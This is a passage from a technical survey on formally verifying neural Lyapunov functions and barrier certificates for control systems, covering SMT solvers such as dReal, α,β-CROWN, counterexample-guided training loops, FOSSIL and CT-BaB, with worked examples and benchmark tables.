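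Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is decidable whenever every variable has finite bounds. For a single equation f = 0, they lay a grid over the region, fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any state and some nearby grid point, and compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If some computed value is below δ/2 in absolute value, the true value there is below 5δ/8 in absolute value, so the loosened equation has a solution. Otherwise |f| is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore at least δ/8 everywhere, so f is never zero.

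Such a grid would be enormous, so practical solvers use branch-and-prune. Pruning discards parts of a box that interval arithmetic shows to contain no solutions. Gao and colleagues give the example of x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y were between 2 and 4, the left side would be at most −2, so the solver can cut the range of y to [0, 2]. When pruning makes no more progress, the solver splits the box. It returns "unsat" once it has discarded every box, and "δ-sat" if a box survives after becoming very small. Because pruning never discards a true solution, "unsat" is exact despite the rounded arithmetic.

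For Lyapunov functions, dReal therefore never accepts a false inequality, but it can reject a true one. In the running example, the Lie derivative at (0, 0.2) is −0.0032. With δ = 0.01, this state satisfies the loosened condition, so dReal may report it as a counterexample although V is correct. The default δ = 0.001 rules out (0, 0.2) as a counterexample but not (0, 0.1), where the Lie derivative is −0.0002. Halving the distance from the origin along this axis brings the Lie derivative 16 times closer to zero, so δ has to shrink quickly as the check approaches the equilibrium.

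The barrier certificate B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 does not have this problem. Wherever B is within 0.01 of zero, the Lie derivative is below −0.7, so even with δ = 0.01 the loosened formula has no solution and dReal must return "unsat".

Gao and colleagues argue that a δ-sat answer is informative because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe can hardly count as safe. This argument is good for barrier certificates but weaker for Lyapunov functions, whose Lie derivative must approach zero at the equilibrium however robust the system is. False alarms do little harm during training. Chang and colleagues add the states the solver reports to the training data, so a spurious counterexample only adds another sample.

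### How far SMT solvers get in practice

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, tested four SMT solvers on certificates written by a language model, accepting only an "unsat" answer as proof and treating δ-sat as inconclusive. When the solvers could not settle an inequality, a language model tried to write a proof for the proof checker Lean.

SMT solvers proved 253 of the 296 inequalities in the 81 certificates that passed. Of the remaining 43, the solvers timed out on 13 and returned δ-sat on 8. Another 19 went straight to Lean, and the last 3, which state that V grows without limit, had no SMT encoding. Lean proved all 43, so all 8 δ-sat answers were false alarms.

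When Cao and colleagues gave the SMT solvers all 81 certificates without help from Lean, the solvers proved all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the 40 for non-polynomial ones. These figures make the whole approach look somewhat better than it is, because the sample contains only certificates that had already passed.

One of their examples shows how the solvers' restrictions combine. The inequality contained cos x₁ and set no explicit bounds on the state. Z3 and Yices do not support the cosine, and dReal needs finite bounds on its variables. The remaining solver, cvc5, ran out of time, so the inequality went to Lean. But the inequality only concerned states on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Adding those bounds would have made dReal usable without changing the claim.

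### Encoding ReLU networks with yes-or-no variables

A ReLU neuron returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such neurons is piecewise linear. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used this to check candidates exactly without an SMT solver. They described each neuron by linear inequalities and one variable β that can only be 0 or 1. If the input y lies between −1 and 2, for example, the output w satisfies

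w ≥ y, w ≥ 0, w ≤ 2β, w ≤ y + 1 − β.

With β = 1 the last inequality becomes w ≤ y, which together with the first gives w = y. With β = 0 the third becomes w ≤ 0, so w = 0. The four inequalities therefore allow exactly the values that the neuron can produce. (The networks in the paper used "leaky" ReLU neurons, which have a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs, and the encoding is similar.)

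The system here moves in discrete steps, so V must decrease from each state to the next. Dai and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver to find the largest value of V(next) − V(now) + ε₂V(now) within a box of states, where ε₂ is a small positive number. If the maximum is zero, the expression's value at the equilibrium, V decreases everywhere else in the box. If the maximum is positive, the solver returns the state with the worst violation, along with others found during the search. A second maximisation checks that V is positive.

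Mixed-integer linear programming requires every function in the problem to be piecewise linear, including the system's dynamics. Dai and colleagues therefore trained ReLU networks to approximate the dynamics of a pendulum and two drones, and their proofs apply to those approximations. Each ReLU neuron adds a binary variable, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

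### Linear bounds and α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN came out of machine-learning research on neural networks and handles a much wider range of functions. Like interval arithmetic it computes bounds over boxes, but the bounds are linear functions of the state rather than plain numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how it proves that a function F is positive on a box:

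1. It represents F as a computation graph, a chart of elementary operations such as additions, products and activations. The graph can contain V, the controller and the system's dynamics together.
2. For each nonlinear operation it finds a linear function that stays below the operation and one that stays above it, over the range its inputs can take. For a ReLU neuron with input between −1 and 2, the upper line is (2/3)(y + 1), and the lower line is αy for any α between 0 and 1.
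3. It starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each operation with one of its two linear bounds. To bound F from below, it uses the lower one where the operation enters with a positive coefficient and the upper one where the coefficient is negative.
4. When it reaches the inputs, it has a linear function a·x + b that is never above F. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute. If the minimum is positive, F is positive on the whole box.

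The whole pass takes about as long as computing one gradient of the network.

The running example shows the gain over intervals. Take the box [0.5, 1]² again, where interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 1.375, and write s for x₂², which lies between 0.25 and 1. Suitable linear upper bounds for the three terms are

−2x₁² ≤ 0.5 − 2x₁
2x₁s ≤ 2x₁ + s − 1
−2s² ≤ 0.125 − s.

The first and third are tangent lines, and the second is a standard bound for products over a box. When they are added, x₁ and s cancel, leaving −0.375. This is the exact maximum, so a single pass proves the inequality on a box that interval arithmetic had to split into 13 pieces. Interval arithmetic misses the cancellation because it reduces each term to a numerical bound before adding.

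But the result depends on the choice of lines. With tangents at the middle of each range and the same product bound, the upper bound on the box is about 0.03, so the check is inconclusive. The "α" in the verifier's name refers to parameters of such lines, such as the slope of the lower ReLU line, which the verifier tunes to tighten the bound.

If the bound still fails, the verifier splits the box. It can halve the longest edge, or the edge along which the linear bound varies most. The calculations for different boxes are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

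The verifier can also split on a neuron and treat the cases y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 separately, so that the ReLU is exactly linear in each. But *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a split may not tighten the bounds by itself, because the calculation bounds each neuron independently and does not use the new constraint when bounding the others. The "β" in the name is a multiplier used to include the constraint in the bound. In the case y ≥ 0, F is at least F − βy for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on F − βy over the whole box is also a lower bound on F in that case. The verifier searches for the β that gives the best bound.

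*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tightens the bounds with Taylor expansions, which combine the function's slope with a limit on how quickly that slope can change. Each box takes slightly longer to check, but the verifier needs far fewer boxes.

### Sublevel sets and gradients

α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as regions, but a stability proof usually concerns a sublevel set V ≤ c₂. Li and colleagues solve this by moving the restriction into the formula. "If V(x) ≤ c₂, then the Lie derivative is negative" means the same as "the Lie derivative is negative or V(x) > c₂", and the second form makes sense at every state in a surrounding box. Their full condition for continuous time is that each state in the box satisfies at least one of

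∇V·f + κV ≤ 0, V > c₂, V < c₁,

where κ is a positive constant that sets a minimum rate of decrease, and c₁ is a small level that leaves out the neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The verifier bounds all three expressions together and finishes with a sub-box as soon as one of the alternatives holds throughout it.

A second condition stops trajectories from leaving through the sides of the box. At each state on a side, either the motion does not point outwards or V > c₂. Together the two conditions guarantee that a trajectory starting in the box with V ≤ c₂ stays there and reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time. In discrete time a trajectory could leave the box without landing on a side, so the verifier checks instead that the next state is in the box.

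This can certify a much larger region than the simpler method of fitting a sublevel set inside the box. On the box |x₁| ≤ 0.5, |x₂| ≤ 1 in the running example, the simpler method gave the disc V ≤ 0.25, which covers 39% of the box. The motion points out of the box only on the side x₁ = 0.5 where x₂² > 0.5. There V is above 0.75, so both conditions hold with c₂ = 0.75 if κ is small enough. The region inside the box where V ≤ 0.75 covers about 82% of the box.

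In continuous time the verifier also needs bounds on ∇V, which is not an output of the network. The software therefore extends the computation graph with the chain-rule operations that compute the gradient, and bounds them like any others.

α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient from many states in the box towards a violation. If it finds one, it returns "falsified" with that state. Otherwise it computes linear bounds in a single pass, then starts splitting the box, and returns "verified" once every sub-box has passed. If time runs out first, it returns "unknown". It therefore tends to return "unknown" for a true inequality with a very small margin, whereas dReal may report a false counterexample.

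### Choosing between the checkers

| Checker | Functions it accepts | Counterexamples | Can its result be differentiated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | Polynomials | Exact | No |
| dReal | Also tanh, sine, exponentials and others, with bounded variables | May be spurious, by up to δ | No |
| Mixed-integer program of Dai and colleagues | Piecewise linear networks and systems, in discrete time | The worst violation in the box | Yes, at most parameter values |
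| α,β-CROWN | Graphs of supported operations, including ReLU, tanh, sine, exponentials and products, on a box | A violating state, if the search finds one | Yes |

All four can return a violating state, which a failed sum-of-squares test usually does not provide. An exact solver is the natural choice for a small polynomial candidate because neither of its answers needs interpretation. For tanh networks, the choice is mainly between dReal and α,β-CROWN. Software from Li and colleagues makes it easy to try both, because it accepts dReal scripts after a change to one import line.

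The last column matters for training because an SMT solver returns a verdict and perhaps a state, but not how a small change in the network's weights would affect the outcome. The bounds of α,β-CROWN come from ordinary matrix operations, so one can compute their gradient with respect to the weights and train the network to improve them directly. Dai and colleagues obtain a similar gradient by fixing the yes-or-no variables at their best values, which leaves a linear problem whose optimum has an explicit formula. That gradient is undefined at weights where a tiny change would alter those best values.

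## How does training against counterexamples produce a Lyapunov function?

Gradient descent can make a network satisfy Lyapunov's inequalities at a few hundred sampled states, but a proof needs them at every state. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) bridges the gap by alternating between training and checking:

1. The proposer trains V until the inequalities hold at every sampled state.
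2. The checker searches the whole region for a state that violates them.
3. If the checker proves that no such state exists, V is a certificate and the loop ends. Otherwise the violating state joins the samples and training resumes.

The method comes from research on writing software automatically. Abate calls it unintuitive to pair an imprecise trainer with a formal checker, but finds that the pairing works on a surprising range of problems. Control researchers first used the method with polynomial candidates, as in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018). Chang and colleagues then replaced the polynomial with a neural network.

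### Neural Lyapunov Control

Chang and colleagues train two things together, a tanh network for V and a controller u, so f below includes the controller's effect. They avoid ReLU neurons because those have kinks where the Lie derivative does not exist. Ideally, training would minimise the worst violation anywhere in the region. Finding that takes a global search, which they leave to dReal. Training minimises an average over N sampled states instead, the empirical Lyapunov risk:

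L = (1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

Each max term is zero where its inequality holds and equals the size of the violation where it fails. Every Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does V = 0, which is not a Lyapunov function, so the checker must still verify any candidate with zero risk.

The running example, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂² and dx₂/dt = −x₂³, can be worked by hand. Let V = x₁² + cx₂², with c as the only trainable number, starting at 0.2. At the sampled states (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), the Lie derivatives are −0.4, −0.275 and −1.9, so the risk is zero. But the checker can return the counterexample (0.5, 1), where the Lie derivative is +0.1. Adding this state to the samples makes the risk 0.025. The risk falls as c rises, so gradient descent raises c to 0.25, where the risk is zero again. This V still fails, because its Lie derivative is zero all along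 the curve x₁ = x₂²/2. If training adds a margin, penalising any Lie derivative above −0.01 at the four states, c rises to 0.255 and V passes everywhere.

Neural Lyapunov Control starts the weights of V at random but starts the controller from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), because gradient descent rarely finds a good controller from a random start. LQR is a standard design that linearises the system at the equilibrium and computes the linear feedback with the lowest quadratic cost. Training then adjusts the controller and V together.

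Chang and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum balancing upright, a wheeled vehicle following a circular path, a hovering aircraft driven by a ducted fan, and a robot balancing on two links. The times in their paper have no stated unit but are presumably in seconds.

| System | State variables | Samples | Iterations | Learning time | Falsification time (dReal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 500 | 430 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
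| Path following | 2 | 500 | 610 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 458 |

Training took most of the time, and dReal never took more than about 7%. For the last two systems, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal, which a later section discusses.

For the pendulum, the inequalities hold on a disc of radius 6, apart from a small ball around the equilibrium. The certified region of attraction is the largest sublevel set inside that disc. Across all the examples, Chang and colleagues report regions 300% to 600% larger than those from LQR. In their comparison with sum-of-squares, they report that the sum-of-squares function for the pendulum passed dReal's check, but that many trajectories escape from its region. No trajectory can escape from a sublevel set inside a correctly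 checked region, so the two statements cannot describe the same region and the same dynamics.

These results use one set of physical parameters per system. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reran the method on 150 pendulum cases with different masses, lengths and random seeds, and 55% of them produced a function that passed the method's own check. Adding a loss term that ties the growth of V to the distance from the equilibrium raised the rate to 89%. (Chang and colleagues use a similar term to enlarge the region of attraction.) The method failed on all 90 path-following cases.

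### Choosing the network to suit the solver

Abate and colleagues kept the loop but used the squaring neurons described earlier. Z3 can check such a network right up to the equilibrium, so the method proves full asymptotic stability. Their loss has a margin of 0.01 on both inequalities. It still gives a sample a small reward for exceeding the margin, which pushes V away from borderline cases that are hard for a solver to check.

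Abate and colleagues also add 20 random states from the neighbourhood of each counterexample to the training data, whether or not those states are violations themselves. If the network trains on the counterexample alone, it can fix that state by bending V a little around it, and the checker then finds another bad state close by. The extra states are meant to avoid long sequences of near-identical counterexamples. On their example from the previous section, dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y on the disc of radius 100, the loop succeeded in the third round, after two counterexamples.

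Larger discs were harder. At radius 500, a network with two neurons timed out, one with 50 took 12 seconds, and one with 200 took 372 seconds. A single layer of squaring neurons always computes a quadratic, and two neurons are enough for any non-negative quadratic in two variables. The difficulty must therefore lie in training, and not, as Abate and colleagues suggest, in small networks' lack of flexibility. For V = x² + cy² to work on a disc of radius γ, c has to be about γ²/4, which is 62,500 at radius 500. Gradient descent is slow to reach such a lopsided function, and extra neurons may give it more ways to get there.

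Abate and colleagues compared methods on four polynomial systems that have no global polynomial Lyapunov function, considering only states with no negative coordinates. Their loop succeeded up to radius 500 on the first system, 100 on the second, and 1,000 on the other two. Neural Lyapunov Control succeeded only up to radius 1 on each system, with a ball of radius 0.1 left out, and timed out on anything larger. SOSTOOLS reached radius 800 on the first system, further than either of the others, but only 25 on the second. On the last two, it returned functions with such badly scaled coefficients that Z3 could not finish checking them.

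### FOSSIL

The same research group turned the method into a tool called FOSSIL. As Edwards, Peruffo and Abate explain in *Fossil 2.0* (2023), the user writes a short file with the equations, the property to prove, the region, the number of samples, the network's layers and the solver. The first release could prove stability and safety. The second can also prove that a set chosen in advance lies in the region of attraction, that the system settles while avoiding an unsafe set, or that it reaches a goal in finite time and avoids unsafe states on the way. The last property allows the system to leave the goal afterwards and become unsafe, so two further properties require it to stay in a final region for good.

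Training often leaves coefficients as small as 10⁻⁸, which slow an SMT solver down, so FOSSIL also rounds them before the check. The proof therefore applies to the rounded function. When the checker returns a counterexample, FOSSIL adds random states around it, as before, and also follows the gradient from it towards a worse violation. *Hyperlyve* (2026), an exact checker for ReLU networks, comes with a training loop that likewise looks for the worst violation near each counterexample, and also draws fresh samples in every round.

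When FOSSIL must also find a controller, it adds a loss term that does not involve V. The term is the average cosine of the angle between each sampled state and the direction of motion there, and it is lowest when the system heads straight for the origin. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) reports that adding the term raised the success rate in tests on six control problems from 80% to 97%.

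The same paper lists results for 25 benchmarks, nearly all with two or three state variables, each run from ten random starts. Every run succeeded on 17 of them, usually within a minute. The lowest success rate on any benchmark was 50%.

### When the loop does not end

A failed loop proves nothing about the system. On the benchmark with the 50% rate, five runs proved the property, so the other five can only have failed because of their random starts or the limit on the number of rounds.

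Training can also fail because the network cannot represent a valid Lyapunov function. Edwards and colleagues introduce their tool with the system dx/dt = y − x³, dy/dt = −x on the unit disc, and a network with one layer of five squaring neurons, which computes a quadratic. Close to the origin the state moves almost in a circle, so any quadratic other than a multiple of x² + y² increases on part of that path. The Lie derivative of x² + y² itself is −2x⁴, which is zero on the whole y-axis. A checker that requires strict decrease must therefore reject every candidate from this network, although the origin is asymptotically stable. Adding a small term of degree four fixes this, since V = x² + y² − 0.1xy³ passes on the unit disc.

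Even when the candidate family contains a valid V, the loop can keep getting closer to one without ever reaching it. In the running example, V = x₁² + cx₂² works for every c above 0.25. With c = 0.2, the checker might return a state that stops being a violation once c passes 0.225. If training raises c only just beyond that, the next counterexample can require c to pass 0.2375, and the one after it 0.24375. Each round halves the distance to 0.25, and c never gets past it. In *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022) studied convex piecewise linear candidates with a fixed number of pieces, for systems that switch between linear modes. They found that their basic loop can also run forever.

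A cutting-plane method chooses each new candidate from the middle of those that remain. Suppose a candidate has one coefficient, c, between 0 and 1, and a counterexample has excluded everything up to 0.225. The midpoint of what remains is about 0.61, which passes at once. With more coefficients, each counterexample excludes all the candidates on one side of a plane. According to *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), earlier work on control Lyapunov functions in effect picked the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining set, so that every failure removes a good share of the set. If the valid candidates fill some minimum volume, the loop is guaranteed to find one. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) proves a limit of order n³/ε² rounds for candidates given by an n×n matrix, where ε reflects how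 much room the valid matrices occupy. There is no such limit if no valid matrix exists.

A margin can also guarantee that the search ends. *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (2022) requires the proposer to satisfy stricter inequalities at the samples than the checker tests, so each candidate also passes at all states close to the samples. Any new counterexample must therefore be at least a minimum distance from all the old ones, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many such states.

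Neither argument carries over to neural networks in general. The cutting planes require inequalities that are linear in the unknown coefficients, but for a network the inequalities are not linear in the weights. Both arguments also require the proposer to find a candidate that fits the samples whenever one exists, and gradient descent may fail to do so. Edwards and colleagues note that dReal can also keep returning false counterexamples to a V that is already correct. An exact checker such as *Hyperlyve* returns no false counterexamples, so its loop stops at the first V that satisfies the conditions it tests.

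### Conditions that hold for any weights

If the network's structure guarantees some of the inequalities, the proposer doesn't have to learn them and the checker doesn't have to check them. Positivity is the easiest to guarantee this way. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, set V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the sum of the squared outputs of a network φ. This is never negative, and it is zero only where φ is zero. To make φ zero only at the origin, they leave out constant terms and use activations that are zero only at zero, such as tanh. The top part of each weight matrix has the form GᵀG + εI, with ε > 0, which is invertible for every G, so a non-zero state stays non-zero through every layer. This construction requires each layer to have at least as many neurons as the one before.

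A later construction has no such restriction. For an equilibrium at the origin, it sets

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁

where φ is any network with one output, R is a trainable matrix and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at the origin.

The decrease condition is harder to build in because it depends on the dynamics. Lu and colleagues come close for systems of the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u by deriving the controller from V. The first part of their controller is

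u₁ = −(∇V·f) gᵀ∇V / ‖gᵀ∇V‖²

Substituting u₁ gives ∇V·(f + gu₁) = 0, so u₁ exactly cancels the effect of f on V. The second part then decreases V. This fails where u₁ exceeds the motors' limits. It also fails where gᵀ∇V is zero, because no controller can affect V there. Training has to handle these states with a single loss term for the decrease condition.

With the extra term for the growth of V, this method succeeded in 99% of the pendulum cases and 97% of the path-following ones. But Lu and colleagues checked the decrease in V only on a dense grid of states, so these successes are not proofs. Their guarantee that V is positive also has a gap as printed. It relies on adding k·log(1 + (Σsᵢ)²) to V, where the sᵢ are the deviations from equilibrium, but that term is zero at states such as (1, −1), where the deviations cancel. Squaring each deviation before adding them would close the gap.

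A network's structure can also make the remaining check easier. For example, the Taylor bounds in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* rely on networks with built-in limits on their first, second and third derivatives.

### Training on the checker's own bounds

A candidate with no counterexamples can still take hours to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024; published in 2026) gives the example of a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to estimate its state from sensor readings. The best earlier method used a fast gradient search to find counterexamples and trained a controller and V for the drone in 7.5 minutes, but verification with α,β-CROWN then took 8.9 hours. Training had removed the violations the search could find but did nothing to tighten the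 verifier's bounds.

In the running example, V = x₁² + x₂² has no counterexample on the box [0.5, 1]², so the Lyapunov risk there is zero and training on it cannot improve V, even though the interval bound on the Lie derivative is 1.375. For V = x₁² + cx₂², the bound is 1.5 − 0.125c. Training to lower this bound would raise c, and once c exceeds 12, the bound is negative and the box passes without splitting. But a larger c also makes the sublevel sets thinner ellipses. With c = 13, the largest one inside the box |x₁| ≤ 0.5, |x₂| ≤ 1 covers 11% of that box, compared with 39% for c = 1.

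The method of Shi and colleagues, CT-BaB, does this with the linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses. It works in discrete time. If x′ is the state that follows x, the violation at x is

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + out(x′)}

where out(x′) measures how far x′ lies outside the region under study. So g is at most zero if x is outside the sublevel set V < ρ, or if V shrinks by at least the fraction κ and the next state stays in the region. CT-BaB covers the region with boxes and minimises

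L = average over boxes B of [max(0, ḡ(B) + ε) + λ·max(0, g(x_B) + ε)] + L_region

Here ḡ(B) is the guaranteed upper bound on g over the box, and x_B is the worst state that gradient search finds there. Both λ and the margin ε are 0.0001, so the bound dominates. L_region penalises large values of V at random states whenever too few of those states lie in the sublevel set. Without this penalty, training could satisfy the other requirements by shrinking the certified region to almost nothing.

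Bounds over a large box are too loose to be useful, so after each training epoch CT-BaB halves every box that has not passed, along whichever coordinate gives the lowest loss. For the quadrotor with a fully known state, it started with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6% passed without further splitting. α,β-CROWN then starts from these boxes and completes the proof by splitting the remaining ones.

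| System (dimension of the check) | Training, earlier method / CT-BaB | Verification, earlier method / CT-BaB | Certified volume, earlier method / CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque limit (2) | 8.4 min / 1.7 min | 33 s / 1.8 s | 239 / 505 |
| Quadrotor, state known (6) | 8.1 min / 1.5 h | 1.1 h / 49 s | 3.29 / 54.4 |
| Quadrotor, sensor readings (8) | 7.5 min / 2.0 h | 8.9 h / 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ / 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

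Verification was 80 times faster for the quadrotor with a known state and 11 times faster with sensor readings. Training took much longer, so the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours in the first case, but it still fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours in the second. Reusing the training boxes was essential for the hardest system, where verification from scratch had not finished after 12 hours.

The certified volume for that system grew 164-fold, making the region about 1.9 times as wide in each of its eight dimensions. It still fills only about 0.1% of the box under study. For both quadrotors, V is a quadratic, so the networks in these proofs are the controller and, when the controller relies on sensor readings, the state estimator. Each network has eight neurons per hidden layer.

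## How are neural barrier certificates trained and checked?

A barrier certificate B must be nonpositive on the starting states, positive on the unsafe states, and decreasing along trajectories wherever B = 0. Unlike Lyapunov's conditions, these involve no equilibrium, so B can satisfy them all with a margin. In the running example, where the starting states form a disc of radius 0.5 and the unsafe states are those with x₁ ≥ 1.5, the function x₁² + x₂² − c is a barrier certificate whenever 0.25 ≤ c < 2.25. The decrease condition is harder to handle because it applies only on the surface B = 0, which moves every time training changes B.

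Some safe systems have no certificate of this kind, so Edwards and colleagues' statement that every safe system has one is slightly too strong. For example, a system that never moves is safe whenever it starts outside the unsafe set. But B must equal zero somewhere between the initial and unsafe sets, and its rate of change there is zero, not negative as the certificate requires.

### A loss term for each condition

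FOSSIL, the tool from the previous section, trains B on samples from the starting set, the unsafe set and the whole state space. Its loss has one term for each condition:

L = (1/N_I) Σ m(B(x)) + (1/N_U) Σ m(−B(x)) + (1/N) Σ m(∇B(x)·f(x))

The first sum runs over the N_I starting samples, the second over the N_U unsafe samples, and the third over the general samples, out of N, where |B(x)| ≤ ε. The function m is increasing, so larger violations add more to the loss. A common choice is softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of max(0, z). With max(0, z) itself, the useless function B = 0 would have zero loss.

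The third sum uses a thin band around the zero level because a random sample almost never lands exactly on it. If B is steep, the band may contain no samples, and the sum is then zero regardless of how the system moves there. The solver's counterexamples make up for this, because the solver searches the zero level itself.

Edwards and colleagues ran FOSSIL ten times on each of three safety benchmarks. It succeeded every time on a system with two variables, taking 3.4 seconds on average. On a system with three variables, where it also had to find a controller, it took 12 seconds and succeeded nine times. On a system with eight variables, it took 52 seconds and succeeded seven times. The network for the eight-variable system has only linear neurons, so B is a linear function and its zero level is flat. FOSSIL can handle eight dimensions here partly because this simple shape is enough.

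### Enumerating the regions of a ReLU network

A network of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each region and jumps at the borders between regions. For example, four ReLU neurons can compute

B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1,

because |x| is the ReLU of x plus the ReLU of −x. The states with B ≤ 0 form a diamond with its corners on the axes. The diamond contains all the starting states of the running example and none of the unsafe ones.

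On the upper right edge the gradient is (1, 1) and x₁ = 1 − x₂, so B changes at the rate

−x₁ + x₂² − x₂³ = −(1 − x₂)²(1 + x₂),

which is never positive. On the upper left edge the gradient is (−1, 1) and the rate is at most −0.81. The lower edges mirror the upper ones. No trajectory can therefore leave the diamond, although at the corner (0, 1) the motion runs exactly along the upper right edge and the rate there is zero.

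Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that this kind of check is exact for any ReLU network. In each region B has the form w·x + b. Trajectories cannot leave the set B ≤ 0 if and only if

w·f(x) ≤ 0 at every state x of the zero level, in every region that contains a full-sized piece of it.

(Their paper uses the opposite sign for B.) A full-sized piece has dimension n − 1, so in the plane it is a line segment. The check can skip a region that the zero level touches only at a corner. The theorem assumes that B has no flat patches where it is zero, so w is non-zero in every region that must be checked. The inequality therefore does not have to be strict. It did have to be strict for the earlier example B = x³, because the gradient of that function vanishes on the zero level.

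The algorithm of Ren and colleagues finds the relevant regions by following the zero level:

1. It picks one state where B is positive and one where B is negative, then repeatedly halves the segment between them until it is very short. Interval bounds show which neurons can switch on or off along this short segment, which leaves a few candidate regions to test.
2. From a region that the zero level crosses, it solves a small linear program for each face to find out whether the zero level continues through that face. If so, it adds the neighbouring regions, and it repeats this until no new ones appear.
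3. In each region it minimises or maximises as needed to look for a state that breaks the inequality. If it finds one, B is not a certificate. Otherwise it asks dReal for a proof. For linear systems a linear program settles the question exactly, without dReal.

The conditions on the starting and unsafe sets also need checking only on the zero level, where B = 0. If the starting set is connected, does not touch the zero level and contains a state with B < 0, then B is negative on the whole set.

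With a nonlinear system, dReal's tolerance δ can still leave a correct certificate unproved. For the diamond above, dReal may return δ-sat because the rate at (0, 1) is exactly zero. The larger diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1.2 avoids this because the rate is at most −0.2 on its boundary.

Ren and colleagues compared their method with an earlier exact method from *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023). The earlier method also examines every combination of regions that meet on the zero level, and n regions that share a point form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. The table shows the shortest and longest times that Ren and colleagues report for each system, presumably in seconds.

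| System (dimension) | Neurons per hidden layer | Ren and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 (2) | 32 | 3.9 | 24 |
| Arch3 (2) | 96, 96 | 774 | 1,645 |
| Complex (3) | 32 | 5.3 | 135 |
| Complex (3) | 96, 96 | 19,686 | out of memory |
| Linear4d (4) | 8, 8 | 7.8 | 212 |
| Linear4d (4) | 24, 24 | 22,571 | out of memory |
| Decay (6) | 8, 8 | 348 | 4,381 |
| Decay (6) | 12, 12 | 31,113 | out of memory |

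The newer method reached a definite result for all 24 networks in the comparison, proving some to be valid barrier certificates and others invalid. The earlier method verified five, all for the two-dimensional system, and it cannot prove that a candidate is invalid. Its verifications also depend on a nonlinear optimiser finding the true minimum.

Checking time rises steeply with dimension because the number of regions multiplies. One hidden layer of 128 neurons can divide the plane into at most 8,257 regions, while 20 neurons can divide six-dimensional space into as many as 60,460. The zero level crosses only some of these regions, but the times follow the same pattern, with 205 for 128 neurons on Arch3 and 19,842 for 20 neurons on Decay. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) reduces the number of regions during training by adding a penalty to the loss for each region at the safety boundary.

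### Control barrier functions

So far the motion has been fixed. A control barrier function describes a system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u that still has a free input u, such as a motor's torque, and requires only that some admissible input keeps the system safe. At every state where B = 0, there must be a u in the allowed set U with

∇B·f + (∇B·g)u ≤ 0.

For example, suppose a car approaches a wall at position 0. Its position x is negative, its speed towards the wall is v, and the driver can choose any acceleration u between −1 and 1. The function B = x fails because its rate of change is v, which u does not affect directly. The function B = x + v²/2 has the rate v + vu = v(1 + u). Full braking (u = −1) makes this zero, which is enough because the gradient of B is never zero. If the brakes are worn and u cannot go below −0.5, the lowest achievable rate is v/2, and from some states with B ≤ 0 the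 car can no longer stop in time. B = x + v² works with those brakes and keeps the car further from the wall at any given speed.

An engineer can use a control barrier function with any controller by adding a filter that changes the control input as little as possible whenever it would violate the barrier condition. If no admissible input satisfies the condition, the guarantee is lost.

Statements of the form "for every state there is an input" are hard for SMT solvers to check. FOSSIL avoids them by training a controller together with B and then checking the resulting fixed system. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) removes the choice of input in another way. The rate of change of B is linear in u, and a linear function on a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) has its minimum at a corner, so one can compute the rate at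 each corner of U and keep the smallest. In the car example, the corners are u = −1 and u = 1, with rates 0 and 2v. If each of m inputs has its own interval, the box U has 2ᵐ corners, but one can choose the endpoint that gives the smaller rate for each input separately.

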